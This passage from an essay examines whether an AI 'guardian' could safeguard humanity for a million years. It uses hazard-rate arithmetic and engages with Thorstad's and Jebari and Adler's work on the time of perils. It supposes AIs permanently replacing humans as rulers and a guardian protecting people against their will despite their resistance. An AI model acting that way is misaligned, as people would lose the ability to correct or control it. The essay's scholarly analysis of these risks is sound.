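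Even a small gap in the list of causes would matter over a million years. Suppose an AI guardian's designers eliminated 99.9% of the hazard that empires faced and added no new dangers. The remaining hazard would be about 1 in 220,000 per year, and the guardian would have a 1% chance of lasting a million years. For an even chance, the designers would have to eliminate about 99.985% of the hazard. It is hard to see how anyone could know that a list of causes was that complete.

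An AI guardian could also fail in ways that empires could not. Suppose one copy finds an argument for a way to keep people safe with fewer resources. The argument is wrong, but every copy has the same flaw in its reasoning that hides the error, so they all check the argument and approve it. The guardian then adopts a method that leaves people in danger, even though its hardware is working, its mandate is unchanged and every copy is sincerely trying to protect them.

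### Would an AI make institutions immortal?

To protect people for a million years, an institution would have to survive, avoid decay and keep its power for all that time. AIs need not die of old age, which removes one cause of institutions ending, but the groups they belong to could still end for other reasons. It is less clear how digital minds would affect whether large organisations become rigid or whether one group of AIs eventually displaces another.

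Some kinds of lock-in could occur without any particular guardian surviving. AIs might permanently replace people as the world's rulers, for example, while one AI government followed another every few centuries. This is a serious objection to using arguments for lock-in to forecast a guardian's lifespan, because a mandate to protect people is much more specific than rule by AIs.

Supporters of extreme durability can reply that past groups displaced one another because they had different members and competing aims. If every powerful AI had the same goals, a new group might have no reason to take over, and if it did, it would protect people in the same way. This reply is reasonable, but it holds only if those goals stay the same in every powerful AI, including any the guardian did not build.

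### Would the risk ever fall so low?

Similar doubts arise about humanity's future. Many writers on human extinction accept the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if people survive the next few centuries. The philosopher David Thorstad questions this hypothesis in *High risk, low reward* (2023).

If the risk of extinction is r per century and never changes, humanity can expect to survive (1 − r)/r more centuries. That is four centuries if r is 20% and 999 if r is 0.1%. People who believe the risk is high today can therefore expect a very long future only if they think the risk will later drop enormously. Thorstad accepts that new institutions might reduce the risk for several centuries, but doubts that they would "stand or spawn descendants millions of years hence".

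Those who think the risk is high usually point to the powerful technologies people have invented. Future technologies will probably be more powerful, so Thorstad argues that the same reasoning could lead us to expect the risk to rise. This is a strong point against assuming that the risk will fall, though some inventions also protect people.

The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner gives one argument for expecting the risk to fall. As people become richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they should spend more on safety. In his model, this can push the risk towards zero. *High risk, low reward* objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, but most of the feared risks come from technology. Spending on safety can also create new risks. For example, a system that could deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also be used to send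 one towards it.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, shows that existential risk would have to average less than about 2 in a million per century for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years. By the same arithmetic, an even chance of lasting a million years requires a risk of about 7 in 100,000 per century, which is about 2,400 times lower than Ord's estimate of one in six for this century.

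In a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad mentions the argument that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single power that could manage the risks. He leaves it unanswered because it raises questions too difficult to settle in one paper. His doubts therefore mainly concern a future without such a guardian. The point about technology still applies, because a guardian would have to cope with whatever people or AIs invented next.

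Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, defend the hypothesis without relying on a guardian. They expect the world to develop shared institutions strong enough to settle disputes between great powers. Thorstad had argued that uniting the world would increase leaders' concern for human survival by a factor of at most about twenty, since some countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people. Jebari and Adler reply that the main benefit would come from ending wars and arms races. They point to the Soviet biological weapons programme, which accidentally released anthrax in 1979 and could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox.

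This account of how world institutions could reduce the risk is convincing, but the case that these institutions would last is weaker. Jebari and Adler mostly cite political theorists who expect them to be stable. One of these theorists, Alexander Wendt, argues that people and states will keep struggling until others recognise them as equals, and that only a world state can guarantee this recognition to everyone. If he is right, an AI guardian might be less stable than a human world government, because people might resent depending on a power that was not their equal. A powerful enough AI could survive their resistance, but it would then be protecting people against their will.

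Jebari and Adler claim much less than a million years. They conclude that humanity is likely to survive the centuries, and perhaps millennia, after world institutions emerge, and say that their argument may not support a future of a billion years. Their timescale would be far easier for a guardian to meet. A guardian would have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years if its hazard were only 6.6 times lower than that of ancient empires.
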